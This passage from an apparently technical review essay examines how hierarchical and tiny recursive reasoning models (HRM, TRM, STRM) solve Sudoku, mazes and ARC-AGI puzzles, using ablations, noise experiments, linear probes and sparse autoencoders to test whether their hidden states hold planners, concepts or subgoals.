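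Rodrigues and Kang say that the solution resides in z_H on Sudoku but in z_L on mazes. The Sudoku claim is well supported, but their own figures show that the maze claim is too strong.

The final path has to be in z_H, because the output layer reads only z_H. z_H probably already holds the path before the last segment, because zeroing z_L at that point lowers the score by at most 4.5 points. If z_L held the only copy, the drop should be much larger.

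But z_L also seems to hold a good deal of the route. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed z_H in the last segment, 55% of the outputs were still valid paths, and when they replaced it with a donor's z_H, 66% were. HRM starting from scratch produces valid paths in only 24.7% of mazes after one segment, so the z_L left by the earlier segments must have contributed. On Sudoku there is no sign of such a contribution, since zeroing z_H in the last segment leaves 55.8% of cells correct, fewer than the one-pass Transformer gets.

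It is also unclear why a donor's z_L is so damaging on mazes. It carries the walls of a different maze, so HRM may be copying the donor's route, or it may fail to draw any proper route because its two sources of information about the walls conflict. Either would lower the share of valid paths. Measuring how much the output overlaps with the donor's route would help to decide between them, as would patching in a z_L from the same maze with a different start and goal. Conflicting information cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a donor's z_L also carries the wrong clues on Sudoku, where it is nearly harmless.

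The safest reading is that on mazes both states hold the route, and that z_L influences later updates more than it does on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang argue that this difference comes from the task, since one update can mostly solve a maze but not a hard Sudoku. That is plausible, but they studied only one trained network for each puzzle. The design does not fix what each state does, so a second network trained on the same mazes might use them differently.

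### How far a change spreads across the grid

A global planner should affect the whole grid, while a local worker should affect only a few cells at a time. Miyanishi and Morimura turned this intuition into a measurement called interaction locality. They add random noise to a state at one grid position v, let the computation continue, and record how much the state changes at every position u.

```
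A[u,v]  =  size of ( z_disturbed[u] − z_undisturbed[u] )

           sum of A[u,v] over positions u near v
L(v)    =  --------------------------------------
           sum of A[u,v] over all positions u
```

The locality L is the share of the total change that stays in the neighbourhood. On mazes, the neighbourhood is the disturbed cell and the cells next to it along the route. On Sudoku, it is the 3×3 box. Miyanishi and Morimura compare each score with the share expected by chance for a neighbourhood of that size, which is 9/81, or 0.111, for a Sudoku box. They set the noise strong enough to lower accuracy at the disturbed position by roughly 30%. They tested released checkpoints of HRM and TRM on 50 mazes and 30 Sudokus, and looked at the early part of the run, where the states change most.

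| Model and puzzle | Chance level | Noise in z_L, effect on z_L | Noise in z_H, effect on z_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, mazes | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.580 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.371 | 0.374 |

On mazes, when noise is added to TRM's high-level state (z_H), 58% of the resulting change stays within one cell of the disturbance. When the same noise is added to the low-level state (z_L), the change spreads along the route almost as widely as expected by chance. One would expect the opposite if z_H were a global planner and z_L a local worker. The results make much more sense if z_H is an encoded answer, in which each position mostly represents its own cell, and z_L is where information passes between cells.

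The TRM result is also good evidence that the two states have different functions. TRM uses one network for both updates, so separate weights cannot explain the gap between 0.580 and 0.032. The network must have learned to behave differently depending on its input, probably on whether that input includes the encoded puzzle.

Changes to z_H can still have wide effects later. When Miyanishi and Morimura followed the noise from one high-level update into the next cycle, TRM's score on mazes dropped from 0.580 to 0.039, which is close to chance. They describe this as local writing that recursion gradually spreads over the grid. HRM shows a weaker version of the same pattern on mazes, but the pattern does not appear for TRM on Sudoku, where the score goes from 0.193 to 0.210.

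On Sudoku, HRM's two states differ by only 0.003 on this measure, too little to support any conclusion about their roles. The order of HRM's states also reversed when Miyanishi and Morimura used calculus to estimate the effect of an extremely small disturbance instead of adding finite noise. On mazes, this method attributes 33% of the influence on HRM's low-level state to the same position, compared with 22% for its high-level state. TRM's high-level state is the more local one on mazes under both methods. The claim that high-level updates write locally is therefore solid for TRM on mazes and doubtful for HRM.

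The neighbourhood also includes the disturbed cell. Each update adds to the previous state, so some of the noise stays in that cell. In a separate analysis of Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura left out the disturbed cell and tested whether the remaining effects followed the rules of the puzzle. Cells sharing its box, row or column were affected about as much as chance would predict. Much of the apparent locality within a box may therefore come from the disturbed cell rather than the rest of the box.

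### Features tied to corridors and boxes

Miyanishi and Morimura also looked for smaller units inside each state. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had 2,048 features for the 512 numbers at each position. They then removed features one at a time and mapped which parts of the grid changed.

Two of the features found in HRM are easy to interpret. Removing one from a maze run mainly affects a particular pair of corridors, and removing the other from a Sudoku run mainly affects two of the nine boxes. If a high-level state contained directions for different regions of a puzzle, those directions might include features like these.

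However, there is little reason to read them that way. Miyanishi and Morimura chose these two as their clearest examples, and most of the other influential features are less clearly tied to a region. When they removed each state's 30 most influential features on Sudoku, the effects again matched boxes, rows and columns no more than chance would predict. A feature that affects one corridor could just as easily encode part of the drawn route as an instruction about it.

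The feature results also complicate the claim that high-level updates are local. On mazes, HRM has more features with local effects in its low-level state than in its high-level state, which fits the original idea of the low-level state as a local worker. On Sudoku, the two states are about even. Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise experiments because removing single features can miss effects that many features produce together. Still, which of HRM's states appears more local on mazes depends on the method.

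### What remains of the planner and the worker

The experiments support one part of HRM's original claim, that the two states come to differ through training. The participation ratios separate only in a trained network, HRM on Sudoku can do without z_L but not z_H late in a run, and TRM's single network treats its two states very differently on mazes. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) traces this difference to the training target, which pushes z_H towards valid answers and leaves z_L free to hold whatever helps to improve them. This explanation attributes the difference to where the designers attached the output layer and doesn't require either state to plan.

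Separate networks for the two levels do not seem necessary either. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM one network for each state, as in HRM, its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 82.4%. The two-network version has twice as many parameters, so it may have overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles. But if planning and execution were very different skills, learning them separately should have brought some benefit.

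The idea of two timescales has held up better. Glass and colleagues built a model called STRM that has only one state, but whose 512 channels change at different speeds. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update is:

```
s  ←  (1 − a) · s  +  a · f(s + x)
```

Here f is the network, x is the encoded puzzle, and a is a rate that varies by channel. The fastest channels (a = 1) copy the network's latest output, while the slowest (a = 1/49) average over many outputs. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels. At its best checkpoints, STRM solved 92.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 88.3% for TRM under the same training conditions, and the two were about equal on mazes.

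Glass and colleagues then removed parts of this design and measured Sudoku accuracy at the end of training, where the full model scored 91.2%. Accuracy fell to 86.9% when the output layer could read all the channels, and to 81.9% when every channel had the same intermediate rate. With no averaging at all, it fell to 55.0%, even though that version still solved 99.3% of its training puzzles. The slow channels therefore matter mostly for performance on new puzzles. They argue that the slow state in TRM has the same function, making the training set harder for the network to memorise by delaying and filtering what reaches the answer.

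STRM is a different model, so its results cannot prove what happens inside HRM. They do show that having a slow state and a fast state can be useful even when neither is a planner, which removes one of the main reasons to believe that HRM's slow state is one. In HRM and TRM, the slow state (z_H) is best described as holding the answer as it builds up, and the fast state (z_L) as working material whose importance varies from puzzle to puzzle. To show that z_H is a planner, someone would have to find something in it besides the answer, such as a target for the next few cells, and show that changing it redirects what z_L does.

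## Does the performance come from the hierarchy or from the outer loop?

HRM's two-level design could explain its high scores even if its slow state is not a planner. To test this, researchers train versions of the model that each lack one part and compare the scores. The parts of the hierarchy they can remove are the second network, the second state, and the slower schedule on which that state changes. The outer loop does not depend on any of these, so a network without a hierarchy can use it too.

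### The first tests, on ARC-AGI

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published its own analysis of HRM, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% its designers had reported on public ones. The team considered 32% impressive for such a small model, then tested which parts of the model mattered.

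One experiment tested the hierarchy by replacing both HRM modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and keeping everything else, including the outer loop. Another experiment varied the number of segments.

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer instead of HRM's two modules | At most about 5 points lower |
| Up to 2 segments in training instead of 1 | 13 points higher |
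| Up to 8 segments in training instead of 1 | Twice as high |
| Up to 16 segments in training instead of 1, with only 1 at test time in both cases | More than 15 points higher |
| Learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 segments | A few points higher |

The Transformer matched HRM when both ran for a single segment. HRM did better with more segments, but its lead shrank as the number of segments grew further. Part of that lead may be because HRM does more computation per segment and the Transformer was not tuned. According to the underlying scores Jolicoeur-Martineau quotes, training over many segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while HRM's recursion within each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

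The fourth row of the table is the most surprising. A model that runs for only one segment cannot refine its answer, yet it does much better if it was trained with more segments. This suggests that on ARC the outer loop helps mostly by making training more effective, probably because the network trains on each puzzle several times, starting from a different unfinished answer each time, which makes its training more varied.

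A released version of TRM behaves similarly. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded its answers after each recursion step. The model solved 38.25% of tasks after the first step and 40.5% after the last.

### Why ARC may be a special case

HRM and TRM train on the solved examples that come with each ARC task, including the test tasks. At test time they receive only a new input and a code that identifies the task. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the code with a blank or random one, TRM's score fell from 40% to zero. The network has evidently learned each rule before the test, and applying a known rule may take only one pass.

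Sudoku is the other way round. The rules never change, but each puzzle needs a new chain of deductions, which the network has to carry out at test time. We should therefore expect repetition to matter more there. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained several designs with the same software, including a network without any recurrence:

| Exact accuracy | No recurrence | HRM | TRM |
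|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% |

The exact Sudoku figures deserve some caution, because Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe training on the full set of Sudokus, and Wang and colleagues' HRM was nearly perfect with that much data. Even so, the contrast between ARC and the other two puzzles is large. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the outer loop from that of the inner updates, because the network in the first column has neither.

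### Removing the high-level module

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and its state, and expanded the low-level module from four layers to eight. The result was an ordinary Transformer with a single state, running inside the same outer loop. It performed about as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The paper reports performance only as training curves, without final scores in the text, and the caption does not name the puzzle. This is enough evidence to say that the two models performed about equally, but not to rank them.

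Ge and colleagues also tested early stopping with the original HRM on Sudoku. They ended each run once the halting head's output passed a threshold, and tried many thresholds and two versions of the rule. Neither version beat running all 16 segments. Halting can therefore save computation on puzzles that HRM has already solved, but it doesn't improve the answers.

Learned halting seems to improve accuracy through its effect on training. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed it from TRM's training, accuracy on new puzzles fell significantly, probably because the network spent too long on each puzzle and saw fewer of them. This is consistent with the small gain from halting in ARC Prize's table.

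Ge and colleagues argue that HRM's training method makes it a kind of diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One variety, the consistency model, learns to go from any noisy version to the finished image in a single step. HRM's deep supervision likewise teaches the network to go from an unfinished state straight to the full solution. If this is right, the training method depends little on the hierarchy, since a network with one state can learn the same way.

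The comparison with diffusion models is helpful but not exact. The designers of a diffusion model choose how much noise to add, so the network is trained on a known range of noisy images. HRM is trained on its own unfinished states, which change as it learns. Nothing guarantees that these include the kinds of states it will reach on a hard puzzle.

### The outer loop on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang ran the clearest test of the outer loop on Sudoku. They used HRM's training procedure to train four networks of 25 to 28 million parameters on the standard 1,000 puzzles and their altered copies, then compared these networks with the released HRM on 500 test puzzles.

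| Network | How it repeats | Puzzles solved, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | Updates one state over 16 segments | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | The same, with more sharing of weights | 48.4% |
| Plain Transformer | One pass | 0.4% |
| GRU, an older recurrent network | Reads the cells one after another, once | 0.0% |

The recurrent Transformer has no hierarchy and differs from the plain Transformer mainly in having the outer loop. That loop raises the share of puzzles solved from almost none to about half. The GRU's failure shows that not every kind of recurrence works, and that the network has to process the whole puzzle repeatedly.

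Rodrigues and Kang add that the recurrent Transformer slightly outperforms HRM. I̶t̶ would be unwise to lean on "slightly".

The flat network's best checkpoint was chosen by its score on the same 500 test puzzles. This choice matters a great deal, because one epoch later the network solved only 32.6%. Chance can also move a score on 500 puzzles by about two points. The result shows that a flat network can roughly match HRM on Sudoku.

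Repetition also needs the right training. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* describes a looped network trained only on a final output that blends all its steps, rather than on a separate answer after each segment (deep supervision). It learned all 1,000 puzzles in the standard training set but solved only 6% to 8% of new ones. The Universal Transformer in the table, trained on the same number of puzzles with HRM's procedure, reached 48.4%. The two networks also differ in other ways, including their number of layers, so deep supervision is the most likely explanation for the gap, but not the only possible one.

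Extra segments at test time help much more on Sudoku than on ARC. STRM, the single-state model of Glass and colleagues, solves 85.1% of Sudoku-Extreme with 8 segments, 91.2% with the usual 16 and 96.7% with 64.

### The steps inside a segment

ARC Prize's results might suggest that the updates inside a segment hardly matter. On Sudoku they do. Jolicoeur-Martineau varied their number in both models while keeping the outer loop:

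| Cycles per segment | Low-level updates per cycle (HRM / TRM) | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 2 | 46.4% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 2 / 4 | 55.0% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 3 / 6 | 61.6% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4 / 8 | 59.5% | 84.2% |

HRM gains about 15 points from the first row to the third, and TRM gains 24. But TRM scored 56.5% with its full schedule and HRM's gradient shortcut, less than the 63.2% it scored with the shortest schedule and backpropagation through every update. Extra inner steps help TRM only if training backpropagates through them. This backpropagation is a third source of performance, separate from the hierarchy and the outer loop.

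### One network or two

TRM did better with one shared network than with two, but the two-network version had twice as many parameters. Shakhvalieva and colleagues gave both versions the same number of parameters. Separate networks then did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic puzzles. A second network therefore brings no consistent benefit, though it isn't harmful in itself. TRM's five-point advantage on Sudoku was probably due to the shared network's smaller size and the scarce training data.

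### Why two states beat one, and also seven

The number of states matters more. TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 15.5 points lower with one state, and 9.8 points lower with seven, than with its usual two. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop with one state to storing the answer and the scratch work together, so that each update made while working out how to improve the answer risks damaging it.

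The seven-state version keeps the answer state but splits the scratch state into six, one for each low-level update. This split has no obvious advantage, since the answer already has its own state. It may also make learning harder, because each scratch state changes only once per recursion, while the single one changed six times. The six scratch states all change equally often, so they do not form extra levels, and the result provides little evidence about deeper hierarchies.

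TRM's one-state version changes several things at once. It loses the separate memory, and it also loses the difference between the two kinds of update, since every update now receives the puzzle. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, separated these effects. Their model uses one network for two states, like TRM, but trains with HRM's shortcut. They trained each version five times on Sudoku-Extreme:

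| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two states, puzzle added only to low-level updates | 60.0% |
| Two states, puzzle added only to high-level updates | 58.7% |
| Two states, puzzle added to both | 52.1% |
| Two states, puzzle added to both, with a marker for the state being updated | 58.2% |
| One state, puzzle added to some updates and not others | 51.1% |

The model needs two separate states and a signal that indicates which one it is updating. Adding a second state without that signal barely improves performance, and the signal does not help if both updates write to the same state.

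These results count against the hierarchy as the explanation for the gain. All the two-state versions update the high-level state half as often as the low-level one, so the slower schedule alone does not produce the gain. It also makes little difference which state receives the puzzle, although in HRM's account only the fast low-level worker receives the clues, not the slow high-level planner. The evidence is weaker on mazes, where versions with distinguishable updates averaged 73.1% and the others 69.9%, but only one of twelve comparisons was statistically significant.

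Extra memory can also help a model that has no hierarchy. The looped network in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* solved only 2.5% of Sudokus when its state covered just the 81 cells, even with the full training set. With eight extra positions not tied to any cell, it solved 57.4%. All positions change at the same rate, so the gain comes from memory alone. According to the paper, the need for extra positions is specific to its design, since HRM and TRM work without them.

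### The case for a slow memory

The slow state is the best-supported part of the hierarchy. In STRM, Glass and colleagues removed the two-level structure but kept and strengthened the slow path to the answer. When they removed the averaging that makes this path slow, accuracy collapsed.

That path also seems to make training more stable. TRM fell 11 points between its best checkpoints and the end of training, to 77.3%, as it began to memorise the training puzzles, while STRM fell one point. STRM also did better than TRM on all six puzzle types in a separate collection of pencil puzzles, so the benefit is not confined to Sudoku.

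Some evidence also supports a division between local and global work. Shen and colleagues measured attention, which determines how much each cell draws on every other cell during an update. Low-level updates concentrated more on nearby cells in mazes, and on cells in the same row, column or box in Sudoku. High-level updates drew more widely on the grid. The researchers also restricted attention during a run and found that solving mazes depended on the high-level updates' access to distant cells. These results are closer to the original account of HRM than those of the noise experiments on TRM, although an update can draw on distant cells without planning.

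Two networks with similar scores may still work differently. HRM and a flat recurrent Transformer could each solve about half the test puzzles but solve different ones, or reach the same answers by different methods. A flat network might also develop fast and slow parts within its single state, much like those STRM has by design. Comparing scores can show that HRM's explicit hierarchy is unnecessary for a given accuracy, but we have to examine a network's states to find out whether it has learned something hierarchical.

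## Can concepts or subgoals be found in the hidden states?

If HRM or TRM breaks a puzzle into parts, its hidden states should contain subgoals, which are intermediate targets that the model represents, works toward and completes before moving to the next. In Sudoku, a subgoal might be to fill in the middle box before the rest of the grid. In a maze, it might be to reach a junction that the route has to pass through. A half-correct answer does not count as a subgoal, because any process that gradually improves an answer will produce half-correct answers along the way.

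To show that a model uses subgoals, researchers would have to read an intermediate target from its hidden state before the model reaches it, since afterwards the target looks the same as part of the answer. They would then have to change the target in the hidden state and show that later steps move toward the new target, as they had predicted. Worse output alone would be poor evidence, because many changes to a hidden state make the output worse.

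### A network that passes these tests

One recurrent network has met this standard in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator to try out moves. The agent's network updates its hidden state three times before each move.

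They guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. For each square, they recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The labels describe future moves, so the researchers could assign them only after each game had finished.

Simple classifiers could predict these labels from the 32 numbers at a single square in one layer of the agent's state, and did far better than classifiers given the board itself. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, the predictions improved over the 15 extra updates, so the plan was getting better before the agent acted on it.

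To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. During play, they added the classifier's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Change to the third layer | Classifier's vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
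|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result is more convincing, because success with random vectors on the agent's own path varied widely between sets. The effect on boxes was also weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. Overall, though, this is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them. The plans consist of moves rather than named subgoals, but a route that takes one box to one target is close to a subgoal.

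### What can be read from HRM's states

The classifiers in the Sokoban study were linear probes, the same tool that Rodrigues and Kang applied to HRM. To answer a yes-or-no question about a hidden state z, a linear probe computes a weighted sum:

```
score  =  w · z + b          answer "yes" if the score is above 0
```

Training fits the weights w and constant b to labelled examples while the model under study stays fixed. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving the state along it makes "yes" more likely.

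Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on both of HRM's states at several points in the run. For Sudoku, the properties they probed for included whether a cell's current digit is correct and whether it repeats elsewhere in its row, column or box. For mazes, they included whether the decoded path is valid. The last column below gives the baseline score from always choosing the more common answer, regardless of the state. Rodrigues and Kang do not report these baselines, but their other experiments allow rough estimates.

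| Question | z_H, first → last segment | z_L, first → last segment | Estimated base rate, last segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the digit repeat in its row? | 74.1% → 88.3% | 71.4% → 88.2% | At least 64% |
| Is the digit correct? | 71.3% → 82.5% | 67.7% → 83.3% | 78–82% |
| Is the maze path valid? | 84.6% → 95.7% | 68.3% → 92.1% | 92–93% |
| Does the maze match the answer key? | 85.7% → 77.5% | 76.1% → 75.8% | About 75% |

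Several of these scores are much less impressive when compared with the base rates. About 93% of HRM's final maze paths are valid, so always answering "valid" does as well as the probe on z_L. The probe on z_H makes perhaps two-fifths fewer errors than always answering "valid", a modest gain on test sets of 200 mazes.

The rise in z_L's score from 68.3% to 92.1% is also misleading. After the first segment, only about a quarter of paths are valid, so always answering "invalid" would score about 75%, more than the probe's 68.3%. The best maze result is for z_H after the first segment, where the probe beats the base rate by about nine points.

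The base rate for rule violations is harder to determine. Correct digits in a row are all different, so when cells in a row share a digit, at most one of them is correct. The number of clashing cells is therefore at most twice the number of wrong ones. With about 18% of cells wrong at the end of a run, at most 36% can clash within their rows, and always answering "no clash" would score at least 64%. The true figure could be anywhere above that, including close to 88%. Bush and colleagues faced the same problem, since most Sokoban squares have the label "never", so they used a score that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

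Each violation probe receives the hidden state at only one cell, so it cannot compare that cell with its neighbours. If the probes do beat the base rate, HRM must already have made that comparison and stored the result.

But the row, column and box probes probably all read a single signal that something is wrong at a cell, rather than a separate check of each rule. Rodrigues and Kang compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. In z_H at the end of the run, the three probes have an average cosine of about 0.95. Two probes trained on the same question from different random starts have a lower cosine, 0.71. The labels make a shared signal more likely, because a wrong digit often breaks more than one rule.

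These labels all describe the puzzle, the current grid or the finished solution rather than an intermediate target, so even perfect probes would have detected concepts, not subgoals.

### Removing what the probes read

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Rodrigues and Kang tested for this by directional ablation, which removes one direction from the state and lets the run continue:

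```
z  ←  z − (z · ŵ) ŵ
```

Here ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The product z · ŵ measures how far the state extends along that direction, and the subtraction reduces this to zero without changing the parts of the state perpendicular to ŵ. In two dimensions, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Removing any direction may do some harm, so Rodrigues and Kang also removed the same number of random directions. On both Sudoku and mazes, removing the probes' directions had little effect, about the same as removing random ones. They conclude that HRM does not particularly depend on the directions their probes found.

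That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't mean that HRM doesn't use the information. When two directions have a cosine of 0.71, removing one leaves about 70% of the other's length, so a second probe might still be able to read the same fact. HRM could also recompute the missing information at its next update. The experiment only erased a signal, whereas Bush and colleagues inserted one with a known meaning and predicted its effect.

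Probe results also depend on which concept is tested, as a Sudoku experiment on another kind of network shows. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies an eight-layer Transformer trained to write out a solver's moves one by one. Probes for the digit in each cell peaked at about 80% accuracy, while probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers.

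Those directions also causally affect the network's moves. When the researchers changed three of them to indicate that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the cell about to receive it, the network's preferred move changed in up to 99% of cases. They also found 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left, which Sudoku players call a "naked single". Switching off the neurons for one such cell lowered the probability of the correct move there by 0.59 but hardly affected another naked single on the same board.

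So probing and ablation can find Sudoku concepts that a network uses, if they are represented in a suitable form. This Transformer had an advantage, since its training examples list the solver's deductions in order, while HRM's training supplies only finished grids. But Rodrigues and Kang did not probe for which digits each row, column or box already contains, the target that worked best in this Transformer.

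### Looking for concepts without naming them first

Sparse autoencoders learn their own features, so researchers need not choose concepts in advance. Rodrigues and Kang trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 features on HRM's states. During a run, they converted the state into features, set 50 of them to zero, converted the result back into a state and let HRM continue. They removed either the 50 features with the largest activations or 50 chosen at random. If HRM relied on a small set of important concepts, and those concepts had the largest activations, removing the top 50 should do much more harm than removing a random 50.

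| Puzzle and score | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 points | −3.40 points | 0.43 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 points | +1.28 points | 0.94 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two kinds of removal were equally harmful. None of the three differences is statistically significant. (An appendix gives slightly different Sudoku figures, −3.42 for the random set and p = 0.22, which lead to the same conclusion.)

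Removing fewer features gave a different result. With 16 features removed, the loss was 3.08 points for the top set and 2.13 for the random set, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both losses were about 12 points with 32 features removed and about 4 with 64. It is hard to see why removing 32 features would do three times as much harm as removing 50, so something other than the number of features must be affecting these results.

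One likely cause is the autoencoder. It reproduces a state only approximately, so converting the state into features and back can lower accuracy even if no feature is removed. Rodrigues and Kang measured every loss against an untouched run, so the losses in both columns include this error. On ARC-AGI-2, removing features improves accuracy equally in both cases, which also looks more like a side effect of the conversion than a result of losing useful concepts.

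The number of rarely active features in the dictionary strengthens this suspicion. Of its 2,048 features, 704 never became active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, a typical set of 50 contained only about six features that were active more often than that. Removing such a set should do much less harm than removing the 50 most active features, unless the conversion causes most of the harm. A run that converted the state without removing any features would show how much harm the conversion does.

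Rodrigues and Kang also checked whether single features match single concepts. They compared feature activity with labels for clues, errors, rule violations, naked singles and hidden singles (a hidden single is a digit that can go in only one cell of a row, column or box). They called a feature specialised if its correlation with its best label was more than twice its correlation with any other. No feature qualified, and the one with the strongest match had a correlation of 0.41 with box violations and 0.40 with another label. None of the 14 features they list as most specialised had naked or hidden singles as its best match.

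### The control with full backpropagation

HRM's gradient shortcut gives the earlier updates in a segment no direct training signal, which might explain why its features are so mixed. To check this, Rodrigues and Kang trained two new copies of HRM on Sudoku with the same data and random seed. One used the standard shortcut, and the other used backpropagation through time, which traces the gradient through every update in the segment. They then trained an autoencoder for each copy and repeated the test on 200 puzzles.

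| Training method | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard shortcut | −1.59 points | −1.37 points | 0.39 |
| Full backpropagation within a segment | −29.64 points | −29.63 points | 0.93 |

Full backpropagation made both losses far larger, but the top features still mattered no more than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the training shortcut does not explain why they found no set of important features. They take the larger losses as a sign that the autoencoder captured more of what the second model uses.

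Conversion error could also explain these numbers. Performance dropped by the same amount, to within a hundredth of a point, for two different sets of 50 features, as we would expect if the second autoencoder reproduced its model's states badly and the choice of features hardly mattered. So we can't tell from this control whether full backpropagation creates concentrated features.

Both copies also still detach the state between segments, so neither receives a direct reward for planning across them.

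### Spread out, badly described or absent

Rodrigues and Kang prefer the explanation that HRM spreads its computation across the state. The same 512 numbers at each position have to hold the clues, partial deductions and current answer, which could favour a dense, overlapping code. This fits their earlier experiments, which showed that replacing a whole state can ruin a solution, while removing one direction from it has almost no effect.

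A second explanation is that Rodrigues and Kang looked at the wrong features. They ranked features by the size of their activation, but a feature can be strongly active all the time without affecting the answer, and a weakly active one can change the answer when the choice is close. Rodrigues and Kang raise this possibility and suggest ranking features by their influence instead. Miyanishi and Morimura ranked features by influence when they found their corridor and box features, and they treat those features as hypotheses to test.

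HRM may also have no discrete concepts. It could adjust the probabilities in all cells together, without representing anything like a naked single or a waypoint. The present results don't distinguish this from the other two explanations. I think poorly chosen features are a likelier explanation than Rodrigues and Kang do, because their main evidence for a spread-out code comes from comparisons where conversion error may have been large enough to obscure the results.

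Studies of related models give only hints. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* uses an autoencoder to study TRM on Sudoku. It finds that the model forms its first hypotheses early, and that its features then settle into a roughly repeating pattern that mostly stabilises the answer. A model working through a list of subgoals should activate different features as it moves from one to the next. The repeating pattern is therefore some evidence against subgoals late in a run, but not in the first few segments.

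Shen and colleagues found a more promising candidate in their single-network relative of HRM and TRM. When they decoded its low-level state on Sudoku, some cells came out blank, and the blanks moved from one update to the next. The high-level state always decoded to a full grid. The blanks could mark the cells the model has yet to settle, but Shen and colleagues caution that the decoded grids do not establish what either state computes.

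### The experiment still to be done

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested directly whether HRM or TRM applies Sudoku techniques in a particular order or uses waypoints to solve mazes. The failure to find subgoals with the tools used so far is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of another type of puzzle-solving network, provides labels that could be used for a Sudoku test. It sorts the cells of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles by the technique a conventional solver needs to fill them. The easiest level covers naked and hidden singles, and a much harder one covers chains that follow the consequences of a tentative digit. Researchers could check whether HRM's state after one segment predicts which cells it will settle in the next. They could then alter the state to favour a different box and see whether HRM solves that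 box first.

The order in which cells become correct would not be enough to show that a model uses subgoals, because cells that need only short deductions should become correct early in almost any refinement process. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) grades easier Sudokus by the number of rounds of deduction they need. Its recursive model solves 80% of these at the first stage but keeps improving on hard puzzles until about the sixteenth. A model that makes deductions in order could produce this pattern, but so could one that revises the whole grid at each stage and needs more stages for hard puzzles.

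For mazes, the search for concepts or subgoals would have to start inside the first two segments, because HRM has drawn most of its valid routes by then. The recurrent network in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) works more slowly and may be easier to follow. Its attention moves along a path through the maze over 50 internal steps. This could be a sign of step-by-step route-finding, but testing that would require redirecting the attention and checking whether the route changes with it.

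### Auditing models that reason without words

To understand how a model like HRM reached an answer, an auditor needs to know which facts can be read from its state, and also whether and when the model uses them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) shows why timing matters. It tests a language model that replaces written reasoning with a series of hidden states, using problems whose answer depends on an intermediate result. Swapping in the state from a problem with a different intermediate result at the start of the series changed the answer to match in 90.1% of cases. By the fifth hidden step, the same swap changed it in only 0.5%.

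Designers can also make the state readable from the start. The network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) keeps an explicit list of the digits still possible in each Sudoku cell. Each call to the network crosses some off or reports a contradiction, and if the puzzle is still unsolved, the program tries a digit in one cell. An auditor can therefore follow every elimination and guess. The model solves 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme. However, each call runs 16 internal iterations, and the list does not show how the network reached its eliminations within them.

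## Does the answer improve step by step or all at once?

A recursive model's errors fall smoothly from one segment to the next when averaged over many Sudokus, but in a single Sudoku they often barely fall for many segments and then disappear within one or two.

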